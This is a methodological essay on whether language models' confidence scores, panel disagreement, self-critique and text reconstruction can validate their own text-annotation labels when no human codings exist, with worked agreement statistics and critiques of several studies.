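# Whether language models can be trusted to check their own interpretive labels when no human codings exist

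## Interpretive labels and what it means to have no ground truth

Text annotation, which social scientists usually call coding, means sorting texts into categories so that researchers can count and compare them. Some categories depend on a feature that anyone can count, such as the presence of the word "tax". Others depend on what a text means, and two readers can disagree about even a very short sentence. In one TED talk, a speaker says, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." Two students trained in the linguistics of evaluation both thought the sentence evaluated something, but one chose Appreciation, the category for assessments of things and events, while the other chose Judgement, the category for assessments of people and their conduct. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, prefer Appreciation because the speaker is calling a stretch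 of years weird, but they grant that the speaker may also be implicitly judging why things are the way they are.

Appreciation, Judgement, moral rhetoric, sentiment and a teacher's intent are all interpretive labels, which a reader assigns by judging what a text means. Each stands for a construct, a theoretical concept that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from the words. Researchers now leave much of this inference to large language models (LLMs), which label texts faster and more cheaply than people do. Often no person has coded the texts, so the researcher has only the model's output. The question is then whether evidence from the model about its own labels can replace a comparison with human coders.

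### How people code, and how a model does the same job

Human coding starts from a codebook, the written definitions and rules that coders follow. Writing one takes several rounds. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what computational linguistics papers disclose about their human evaluations. Two of them separately applied a draft codebook to five papers, compared answers, discussed their differences and revised the rules. They did this four times and ended up with 37 questions to ask of every paper. Three more coders then trained for three weeks. They coded ten papers alone, went through each difference with the lead researchers, and coded five more. Each coder then took a separate batch, and a lead researcher rechecked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

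Projects vary in how much they do to make coding consistent. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor* gives the common rule of thumb: two or more coders all code the same 10% to 25% of the data, revise the codebook if they apply it differently, and then work alone. In *Medical Information Provided by Transgender and Gender-Diverse Content Creators on YouTube*, five coders practised on 20 posts until each matched a lead researcher at least 80% of the time. Many teams also meet at the end to reconcile any remaining disagreements. The result is a single consensus label for each text, which several coders reach by majority vote or discussion. Other people commonly use these as the human reference labels when they later score a model.

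Independent coding shows whether the codebook is clear enough for coders to reach the same labels without conferring. Reconciliation replaces their disagreements with a single label, so later users of the dataset may not see that the coders disagreed. When coders are trained to match a lead researcher's answers, their agreement partly reflects that person's reading. Training also does not remove all disagreement. In *Integrating open- and closed-ended questions on attitudes towards outgroups*, coders sorted free-text survey answers. In one of the two studies, they agreed almost perfectly on the primary categories, but their agreement on the secondary categories was 0.64 after training and 0.60 in the main round.

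Researchers give a language model its codebook as a prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example from education research in which students tell a simple chatbot a goal for the coming week and a coder scores how specific it is. Under the rubric, "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A student who adds that this means reading all the materials for Friday morning scores 1, and one who names the five assigned articles and where the course has posted them scores 2. The researcher puts the task and the rules into the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for the model, and sends each conversation as a separate message.

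The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt, and the text it generates from these probabilities is the label. Researchers can force the output into a fixed format, such as one whole number and a short reason. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model picks the most probable token each time and gives nearly the same answer on every run. Fang and colleagues warn that nothing in this procedure makes the most probable continuation the correct label.

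The prompt also lacks the conversations in which human coders usually settle hard cases. For this reason, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) barred human coders from discussing cases in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which compared them with LLMs on tasks from 14 political science studies. Sometimes the prompt lacks the codebook too. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026), a survey of eight journals, found that researchers most often give the model a word or phrase for the concept, such as "offensive", without a definition.

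### Three situations without ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth means the correct answers used to score a model. For interpretive labels, these are nearly always human reference labels. People say a task has no ground truth in three different situations.

In the simplest case, nobody has coded the texts yet. The researcher may or may not have a tested codebook. The texts need not be difficult. In a pilot for the student-goal study, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached agreement above 0.85, so anyone with a new batch of such conversations has good reason to think that right answers exist and that people could supply them. But the researcher doesn't know the model's error rate. The direct way to estimate it is to have people code a random sample and count the model's mistakes. Fang and colleagues also describe a mixed route, in which a strong model drafts the reference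 labels and a person checks them. A researcher who wants to skip human coding needs some other signal that separates right labels from wrong ones, and grounds for thinking that the signal works on this task.

When people have coded the texts but disagree, the problem is how to interpret their labels, so collecting more of the same kind will not help much. Some disagreement is error, such as when a coder misreads the instructions or gets tired. Some is human label variation, where coders give different labels and each has a valid reason. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated chatbot answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

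Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction into a statistical model. In the traditional version each text *j* has one true label, μ_j, and a coder's departures from it come from the difficulty of the text, the coder's stable habits and passing lapses. In the alternative each coder *i* has a truth of their own:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the reading of text *j* that coders share, and δ_ij is the stable difference between coder *i*'s reading and the shared one. A coder can then fail in two senses, by departing from the group's reading or from their own.

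The choice between these versions changes what the data seem to show. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other in 500 pairs, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and reasons again without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted a label as an error only if its own author later rejected it, errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Four annotators are too few to estimate the 1.19 precisely, but the reversal is large. So where coders disagree, the useful evidence is about why they disagree, and it can come from their written reasons, a second look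 at their own labels, or a stable pattern in who accepts whose reading.

Some texts have no single right reading, no matter how many people code them or how carefully. One of the political texts that Nakamura and colleagues list as ambiguous says that nobody needs a safety net "unless you've turned the health system into a highwire act" from which families may fall. A coder can say this contains moral rhetoric because it accuses someone of putting families in danger, or that it doesn't because it uses a circus metaphor to make a point about policy design and never mentions right or wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) traces such cases to tasks that are ambiguous or vague, so that more than one response is correct.

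Disagreement among coders is an unreliable sign of this condition. Coders can disagree about a clear text because one of them was careless, and they can agree on a text open to several readings because they share a habit of resolving it one way. Suppose ten coders all consider both yes and no reasonable for some text, but all pick yes when they have to choose. The dataset then records a unanimous yes. A model that would also mark both options as reasonable, but picks no when it has to choose, scores zero on that text.

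In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a rater to choose one option when several seem reasonable. They propose having raters mark every reasonable option and comparing sets of answers. In a study of toxicity ratings with five commercial LLMs, the model picked by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one picked by theirs. When a text has several reasonable readings, the evidence has to show which labels a careful reader could defend, and an error rate against one label per text does not show this.

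One corpus can contain texts of every kind, and a mismatch between a model's label and a human's does not show which kind a given text is. Nakamura and colleagues note that the model may be wrong, the human label may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both labels.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a label measures the concept it is meant to measure. Content analysts have long treated reliability as a minimum requirement. Hayes and Krippendorff argue in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that conclusions from coded data can't be trusted until the coding is shown to be reliable. But reliable labels can still be invalid, and making labels more reliable can make them less valid. A rule that codes a speech as "climate security"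 whenever both words occur would give the same answer every time, but it would miss speakers who describe rising seas as a threat to their nation's survival without using the word "security". Leaving more to the reader's judgement catches those speakers but produces more disagreement.

The student-goal example shows how a model's scores can be reliable without being valid. In the first prompt they tested, Fang and colleagues asked the model for a specificity score from 0 to 2 but left out the rubric. On ten conversations, the model matched the expert score three times and scored one point higher the other seven. The average expert score was 1.0 and the average model score was 1.7. In one of the seven cases, the model's stated reason described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so it had apparently also scored measurability and actionability, which are separate concepts in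 that field. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so a second run would probably have returned much the same scores, but even identical scores would not have revealed the fault. Comparison with the experts' scores exposed it, and a revised prompt then brought the model's scores close to theirs.

This kind of error is systematic, meaning that it pushes labels in one direction, while random error scatters them. Random error lowers reliability and, in a simple regression that uses the labels as a predictor, tends to make a real relationship look weaker. Systematic error damages validity, and a larger sample does not remove it. The size of a mistake is therefore a poor guide to its harm. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes adjacent errors, where a label is one category away from the true one, as generally less harmful. But all seven mistakes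 in the student-goal test were adjacent, and together they moved the average by 0.7 on a two-point scale.

A label can be true and still invalid. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines texts that name a person but give no clue to their occupation, so the correct label under the codebook is "cannot determine". Models often supplied an occupation anyway, and 98.6% of these unsupported labels were correct for a real person of that name, so a fact-checker would have passed them. They were still invalid because the models relied on what they had absorbed in training, when the task was to label what the text expresses.

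### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of texts on which two labellers give the same label. Its weakness appears when one label is rare. Take 100 texts that two coders check for moral rhetoric, with this result:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

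They agree on 90 texts out of 100. But each of them says no nine times out of ten, and two people who did that at random would agree very often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that one would expect by chance,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would say no with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so Pe is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains this fraction as the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

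Kappa depends on how often each coder says yes and no, so it can change even when raw agreement stays the same. If the coders in the table had both said yes to 45 texts and both said no to 45, and had split the other ten evenly as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. If coder B had instead answered no to all the texts without reading them, raw agreement with coder A would again be 90%, but kappa would be exactly 0.

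The correction depends on how chance is defined, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* sets out several definitions. Under one of them, each observer tosses a fair coin, which fixes Pe at 0.5 and would give the coders in the table a score of 0.80. Cohen's definition uses each coder's own rate of yes and no, and gives them 0.44. Both scores are calculated correctly, but Cohen's version puts most of the weight on the rare label, which is usually the one the researcher cares about.

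Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement that one would expect by chance. To find De for the table, put all 200 labels in one pool, 20 yes and 180 no, and ask how often two labels drawn from it would differ. The answer is 0.181, and since the coders actually differ on 0.10 of the texts, alpha is 0.45. For two coders and two labels it stays close to kappa. Its advantage is that it also handles more than two coders, gaps in the data, and ordered or numerical scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one.

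Published coding shows the same gap between raw and corrected figures. In the political science comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, three human coders who looked for commercial issues in texts agreed on 90% of pairwise comparisons, but alpha was only 0.372. On fiscal policy, they agreed on 88%, yet alpha was 0.734. With 100 texts and a rare category, changing one label can move alpha a lot, so small differences in alpha mean little. The gap also appears on questions that require almost no interpretation. Mei and colleagues wrote deliberately lenient yes-or-no questions about what a paper reports, and their coders reached 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

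Researchers often apply fixed thresholds to alpha. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain* uses a typical set, adapted from Krippendorff: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.80 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower means the team should revisit its rules and training. Many interpretive labels fall short of these thresholds. In a study by Imamovic and colleagues, student coders who had a semester of training but no reconciliation rounds reached alphas between −0.04 and 0.42 for Judgement, depending on the subject of the talk. The researchers blamed the coders' uneven English, fatigue, and a codebook that didn't specify whether to label a sentence's explicit or implied meaning.

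Jaccard similarity suits tasks in which a text can have several labels. It divides the number of labels that two coders share by the number of distinct labels they used between them. If one coder marks a sentence as Affect (an expression of feeling) and Judgement, and the other marks it as Judgement and Appreciation, they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The same measure can compare the sets of texts that two coders picked out. In the table above, 15 texts got a yes from at least one coder and 5 got a yes from both, so the score is also 0.33. Jaccard ignores the 85 texts that neither coder picked, so easy negatives cannot inflate the score, but it does not correct for chance agreement.

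### Evidence from the model itself

All these statistics need at least two sets of labels, and nothing in the arithmetic requires that a person produced either of them. That makes room for self-evaluation, meaning any check of a model's labels that uses only the outputs of that model or of similar models. The main kinds are these:

- Stated confidence is the number that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is of a label.
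- Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the label as it produced it, which some systems let the researcher read off directly.
- Repeated runs have one model label the same text several times, with some randomness or with small changes to the prompt, and count how often the answer changes.
- In a second-pass critique, a model receives the text together with the label and the reasons for it, and either confirms the label or revises it.
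- Panel disagreement measures how far several different models split over one text.
- Rebuilding the text means that a model writes a new text from the label alone, and the researcher checks how much of the original meaning comes back.

Researchers mostly use such signals for triage. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes an established way to save money, in which a cheap model labels everything and passes low-confidence items to a stronger model or a human expert. This keeps people involved. Relying on the same signals as the only evidence that the labels are right is much more demanding. Repeated runs, for instance, measure reliability by construction, but whether they are also evidence of validity is an open question.

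Researchers hold four main views about what should count as evidence. The first is that a model can check its own labels if the researcher picks the right signal and handles it properly. Fang and colleagues hold the second view, that a sample coded by people is indispensable and the model's labels mean little without it. Nakamura and colleagues hold the third, that human coders are fellow annotators whose labels are not automatically the standard. The fourth, reflected in the title of *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026), is that agreement, whether with people or among models, does not show that a label measured the concept.

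## The view that a model can vet its own labels

A filter can be useful even if it never corrects a label. One such filter uses confidence or panel disagreement to pick out the doubtful labels, so that people read only those. Engineers call this selective prediction, and the idea goes back to 1970 work on pattern recognition. It is appealing for interpretive labels because double coding a large corpus can cost more than a project has, and human coders often disagree anyway. The realistic alternative to filtered model labels may therefore be unfiltered ones.

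The view that a model can vet its own labels depends on two claims. The first is that the model's signals rank its labels, so that those near the top are right more often than those near the bottom. The second is that a researcher can know this ranking holds for the task at hand without human labels to test it on. There is good evidence for the first claim on many tasks, but much less for the second.

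### How researchers obtain a confidence score

The simplest way to have a model vet its own labels is to ask how confident it is in them. For *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki added a line to each labelling prompt asking the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. In a comparison on three tasks, adding this line changed accuracy by a median of only 0.2 percentage points. But the confidence number is generated text like any other, and it is sometimes unusable. On 55% of the texts, DeepSeek V3.2 answered with a negative number, which Ibrahim and Zaki treat as a refusal to estimate.

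Token probabilities avoid that problem, but many companies don't release them. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 current models through their commercial interfaces, and none returned usable probabilities.

A researcher can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model gives to the word "true". Kadavath and colleagues made this method well known in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which found that large models could partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Much of the later optimism about self-evaluation starts from this result, although the questions were mainly ones with checkable answers, such as trivia and arithmetic.

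These methods can give very different scores to the same answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, to which the right answer is a concave lens. The scores from one model's token probabilities were 0.59 for the wrong answer "convex", 0.59 for "concave lens" and 0.82 for "concave", although the last two mean the same thing. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 0.32 for the wrong answer and 0.00 for both right ones, so a filter based on that score would have ranked the wrong answer first.

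Models also tend to state higher confidence than their token probabilities imply. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the five models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token-probability confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. A model whose stated confidence is 60 points above its accuracy was right at most 40% of the time. These figures therefore describe models that were failing at their task, but they show that stated confidence can stay high when a model fails.

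### Calibration on subjective labels

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the labels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more labels more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

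Here n_b is the number of labels in bin *b*, N is the total number of labels, and an ECE of zero means perfect calibration. But a low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful filter, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains. If a model labels 70% of texts correctly and states 70% confidence for every text, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't help find the wrong 30%. A filter also needs discrimination, meaning that correct labels get higher scores than wrong ones.

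Ibrahim and Zaki measured both properties for their 19 models on 15 social science tasks, including politeness, persuasion and political ideology. The table shows the medians over the tasks for five of the models.

| Model | ECE | Share of labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
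| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The Claude models are the best evidence for this view. Claude Fable 5.1 gave high confidence to only a fifth of its labels on the median task, and those were nearly always right. Earlier research had found that language models are systematically overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that this is no longer true of every model. Most models are still overconfident, however. GPT-5.6 Luna stated at least 90% confidence for most of its labels, and more than a third of those labels were wrong.

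The signal fails on some tasks, which can't be seen from the medians. One task asks how much empathy a reply shows in an online peer-support conversation, with three possible labels. All 19 models were right between 34% and 39% of the time, which is close to guessing, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Claude Opus 5 had 39% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.51, the same error a model with that accuracy would have if it stated about 90% confidence on every item.

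Noise in the human labels for empathy is unlikely to explain the large models' poor agreement with them, because a much smaller model had already learned their pattern from examples. In earlier work, RoBERTa, trained on human labels for the task, reached an average F1 of 0.72 across the three categories, while the best of the 19 models reached 0.31. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives that it finds. The large models' labels probably reflected a different idea of empathy, applied consistently and with high confidence.

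It's also hard to predict where calibration will fail. Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for every possible label, to do worse than usual at recognising features of Indian English dialect. Its ECE on that task was 0.063, less than half its median on comparable tasks. The three Claude models had ECEs of about 0.27 on the same task, though their medians were near 0.07. A researcher who assumed that a model's calibration on politeness would carry over to dialect or empathy would have been badly misled.

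Filtering by confidence still saved money in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests. They kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 80% and sent the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the stronger model. The confidence score was used only to choose which model labeled each text. This cost 56% as much as using Gemini alone, and median accuracy was 67.4% rather than 67.8%. Whether that accuracy is good enough is a separate question, and they recommend collecting a small set of human labels for each construct before trusting a confidence threshold.

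All these accuracy figures count a label as wrong when it differs from a single adjudicated human label, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from texts with more than one defensible reading. That could weaken the findings for many tasks, but it would not explain why a small trained model did so much better on empathy.

### Adding disagreement between models

If one model's confidence is unreliable, comparing several models' answers might help. *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) tries to build a filter from both confidence and panel disagreement. The study used 71 segments from interviews with four people about academic identity in digital media. Eight model variants, two from each of four model families, decided whether each of ten themes was present in each segment. This gave 5,680 yes-or-no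 decisions, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5.

Average confidence had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement between the models (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Confident models therefore tend to agree with each other. Both quantities come from the models, so the correlation alone does not show whether the labels are right.

Zhao and Liu turn the two signals into a risk score:

S = 0.6 × (1 − c) + 0.4 × d

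Here c is the panel's average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and d is the diversity of its votes, which is 0 when all eight models agree and 1 when they split four to four. Decisions with S below 0.25 go straight into the dataset, those from 0.25 up to 0.45 get a light check, and the rest get a full human review. If all eight models vote yes with an average confidence of 0.7, S is 0.18 and the label is accepted automatically. If two of the eight vote no, S rises to about 0.50 and a person reviews the case. A unanimous label is checked only if average confidence falls below about 0.58, so a mistake that all eight models make with ordinary confidence goes into the dataset unchecked.

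They estimate that this scheme accepts 35% of decisions automatically, sends 15% for a light check and leaves 50% for full review. They also estimate that it saves 65% of human work, although half of the decisions still need full review.

#### The R-squared of 0.979

The most striking figure in the study is an R-squared of 0.979. R-squared is the share of variation in an outcome that a fitted equation accounts for, so 0.979 suggests that confidence and diversity together predict the outcome almost perfectly. The outcome, however, is agreement between the models, and Zhao and Liu compute agreement and diversity from the same eight votes. Agreement is the share of models on the majority side. Diversity is the normalised entropy of the votes, a standard measure of how evenly they split. Once the split is known, both numbers follow:

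| Votes | Agreement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.54 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.750 | 0.81 |
| 5 to 3 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| 4 to 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

A straight line fitted to these five pairs has an R-squared of 0.86 before anyone has labelled a text, so most of the predictive power is built into the definitions. Confidence is the only input that the votes do not already contain, and an equation that used confidence alone had an R-squared of 0.875.

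The fit also estimates three coefficients from only ten data points, one average for each theme. Zhao and Liu acknowledge that this gives the test little statistical power. They repeated the analysis on all 710 combinations of segment and theme and got similar slopes, but a larger sample doesn't help when the predictor and the outcome are two summaries of the same votes. The same objection applies to the values between 0.91 and 0.94 that they report for the five public datasets.

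Zhao and Liu also print the same slope for confidence (30.24) and the same intercept (−54.6) in their equations with and without diversity. If the slope doesn't change, adding a variable whose average is above zero should change the intercept, so at least one of the equations is probably misprinted.

They also searched for the risk score's best weight on confidence and found that it was zero. With diversity alone, the average prediction error was 0.076, compared with 0.109 at the weight of 0.6 that they adopted. They kept 0.6 because it was easier to interpret and carried over better to other datasets, but the main dataset gives no support for it. This result doesn't prove that confidence is useless for finding mistakes, because diversity and agreement are calculated from the same votes, so the search was bound to favour diversity.

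#### The audits by human experts

The evidence on actual mistakes comes from human audits. In one audit, Zhao and Liu gave three experts 266 cases where models disagreed with the original human codes. The experts sided with the models' majority in 87.6% of them. This suggests that most of the disputed human codes were mistakes, which seriously challenges the habit of treating human codes as correct.

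The result depends on what the experts knew, because they may have leaned towards the models' label if they could see which one it was or read a fluent machine-written reason for it. Zhao and Liu do not say that the experts in this audit were blind to the source of the labels. They mention blinding only for a separate audit of a random 20% sample, where the coders were blind to "model identity". That could mean only that the coders did not know which model had produced a label.

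The 266 cases may also amount to less evidence than they appear to. They equal 4.7% of the 5,680 model decisions, the same share that Zhao and Liu give for decisions sent to expert audit. The cases are therefore probably individual model decisions, and up to eight of them could concern the same segment and theme. Since the experts saw only disputed cases, they could not find mistakes that the human coders and the models shared.

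The random audit is better evidence for the filter. In it, fewer than 5% of the automatically accepted labels were wrong. But the panel's majority was wrong only 6.3% of the time overall, so an error rate just under 5% would be a small improvement on accepting every label. Elsewhere, Zhao and Liu say that the accepted 35% of decisions contained only 5% of all errors, which would put the error rate near 1%, a much larger improvement.

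The comparison with human coders also mixes two measures. The 6.3% for the models is an error rate against an adjudicated answer, while the 11.4% for humans is the rate at which two research assistants disagreed. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, only one of them is wrong. An 11.4% disagreement rate therefore means each assistant was wrong about 5.7% of the time on average, plus any mistakes they shared. So the figures don't show that the panel halved the human error rate.

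#### The same signals against known answers

In a later study, *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding* (2025), the same researchers, Zhao and Liu, addressed the more useful question of whether the signals predict correct answers. They gave five models 2,035 items with known answers: Supreme Court cases whose outcome the models had to predict, news articles that might be hyperpartisan, and medical reports to sort by specialty. To discourage overconfidence, they asked each model to rate the risk that it would be punished for a wrong answer, and converted the rating into a confidence score.

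The relationships were much weaker. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 for the medical reports, 0.11 for the court cases and 0.43 for the news articles. Panel disagreement correlated with accuracy at between −0.18 and −0.27. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for 18% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.10 accounts for 1%. The tasks were harder than theme coding, which may explain part of the drop from the earlier study, but the switch from measuring agreement to measuring accuracy probably matters at least as much.

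A weak correlation can still support a useful filter if the top group is accurate enough. Zhao and Liu combined the two signals and sorted the cases into three tiers. On the news articles, accuracy fell as it should, from 96% in the top tier to 76% in the middle and 50% at the bottom. The news task is the closest of the three to interpretive labelling. On the medical reports, however, accuracy was 86% at the top, 33% in the middle and 57% at the bottom, so a researcher who sent only the bottom tier to human readers would have missed the least accurate tier.

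Building these tiers also required human labels. Zhao and Liu chose the weights that correlated best with accuracy and used error rates to set the boundaries between tiers. Weights from one dataset carried over to the others, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.27 in absolute value. This helps a researcher choose a formula for a new task, but it doesn't show how accurate the top tier will be.

### Second-pass critique

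Low confidence or disagreement can indicate that a label may be wrong, but not why. A second-pass critique also examines the reasons for the label and can improve labels considerably, but the amount of human help the critic receives varies greatly.

#### A critic that people taught what to look for

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tested a critic on 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. In the emails, members discuss whether projects should graduate from a probationary period. GPT-4o labeled the emails for six kinds of justification, such as the health of a project's community or the involvement of its mentors, and wrote a short reason for each label.

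The first pass seemed good enough when tested on 120 emails that two experts had coded, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 1.00. One of the researchers then checked 60 positive labels for each of the six codes from the full set of emails and found that between 8% and 54% were false, depending on the code. A researcher who had stopped after the test would have had a dataset in which about half of the positive labels for mentor involvement were wrong.

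Most of the errors were of two kinds. In some, the model ignored the code's definition, for instance by counting an email whose author merely mentioned being a mentor. In others, it counted an email whose author was debating a criterion, such as whether Apache really had a certain rule, but not using it to judge the project. The researchers described both kinds of error in the critic's prompt. The critic, also GPT-4o with the same settings, received the email, the code definition and the first-pass reason. It could reject a label only if it rejected every reason for it. For the mentor code, the prompt also told the critic to be suspicious of authors who mention that they are mentors without linking this to the project's status.

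The critic rechecked four of the six codes. On a random sample of 150 passages, with corrections for how rare some codes were, F1 rose most where the first pass was weakest, from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor involvement and from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market appeal. The other two rechecked codes started at 0.83 and gained 0.05 and 0.04. The critic reread only the 15% of passages with positive labels, so the check added little work but could not recover anything the first pass had missed.

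The process relied heavily on people, who developed the codebook from 16 interviews, coded the test emails, audited 360 labels, classified the errors and rewrote the critic's prompt when the critic rejected too much. The critic's prompt also contained information that the first prompt lacked, because the researchers recognised the problem of debated criteria only during the audit and then tightened their own coding rule to exclude such cases. Some of the gain may come from these clearer instructions rather than from a second reading. A fair test would put the same warnings into the first prompt and compare the results.

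Dunivin and colleagues also first scored the critic on the same audited passages from which they had derived its rules, then reused those passages to stabilise the later estimates. In the random sample alone, the critic reduced the number of positive labels for mentor involvement from seven to five, far too few to measure an improvement. The study makes a good case for human error analysis followed by automated correction, but it doesn't test whether a model can find its own mistakes before a person has described them.

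#### Critics that had only the codebook

A study of online maths tutoring comes closer to that test. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash sort 1,881 utterances from 30 tutoring sessions into eleven categories, such as giving a hint or probing a student's thinking. In self-verification, a model reviewed its own label and either kept or changed it. In cross-verification, another model did the review. The reviewing models received the human-written codebook, with definitions and examples, but no list of known errors.

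Average kappa against the reference labels rose from 0.32 without verification to 0.64 with self-verification and 0.44 with cross-verification. Self-verification improved agreement most in categories that depend on a tutor's intent, which a sceptic would expect to be hardest. Categories with obvious wording, such as praise, were already above 0.60 and improved less.

The effect of cross-verification depended on which model checked which. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, but other pairings lowered agreement. For Claude checking GPT, the paper reports lower scores on several categories in one passage and consistent improvement on reasoning categories in another. Self-verification did better overall, which is surprising because a second model should be more likely to notice the first model's habitual mistakes.

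One of the tested models helped create the reference labels, which complicates all these results. A researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately coded every utterance and disagreed on 501 of them (27%). Another person, who did not know which label came from the model, then chose between the two and picked Gemini's in 53% of cases. The blinding is a strength, and the near-even split is very different from the 87.6% in Zhao and Liu's audit. But nobody checked whether Gemini and the first researcher were both wrong where they agreed.

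This procedure also makes the low starting score hard to explain. Gemini's original labels must match about 88% of the final reference labels. That figure comprises the utterances on which Gemini and the researcher agreed, plus the disputes resolved in Gemini's favor. Yet without verification, the average kappa across the three models was 0.32, and no model was consistently better than the others. Averaging kappa over eleven categories gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, and the prompts may have differed, but the gap is still very large. If the first pass in the experiment was unusually poor, it was easy for verification to improve the labels.

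Ahtisham and colleagues argue that the reference labels did not favour Gemini, since it did not clearly outperform the other models as an annotator. But after self-verification, Gemini had the highest average kappa, at 0.77. The study also had no condition in which a model labelled the utterances a second time without critique, so it can't separate the effect of critique from that of another attempt. Its results are the best sign so far that a model may need only a codebook to be a useful critic. But the researchers needed human judgements to find out which pairs of models improved the labels and which made them worse.

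## Testing a label by having the model rebuild the text

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) tests a model's label by having the model write new texts from it, instead of only reading and critiquing it. The label counts as valid if the new texts resemble the original.

Hansen, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, designed the test for researchers who have no benchmark they trust. She thinks this is common because human coders are subjective, get tired and change their standards as they work. Her approach builds on the econometrics of Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan. They are much stricter, concluding in *Large Language Models* (2024) that the only way to deal with a model's errors is to collect validation data.

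The idea comes from regression. An economist who has estimated a coefficient can put it back into the equation and see how closely the predicted values fit the data. Hansen treats the label as the coefficient and the texts written from it as the predictions. A good fit can still come from a wrong estimate, so she adds two prerequisites.

### How the test works

An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is close to 1 when they point the same way. If *y* is the original text and *t*₁ to *t*_N are the texts that the model writes from the label, the test statistic is their average similarity to the original:

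τ = (1/N) × Σ cos(y, t_i)

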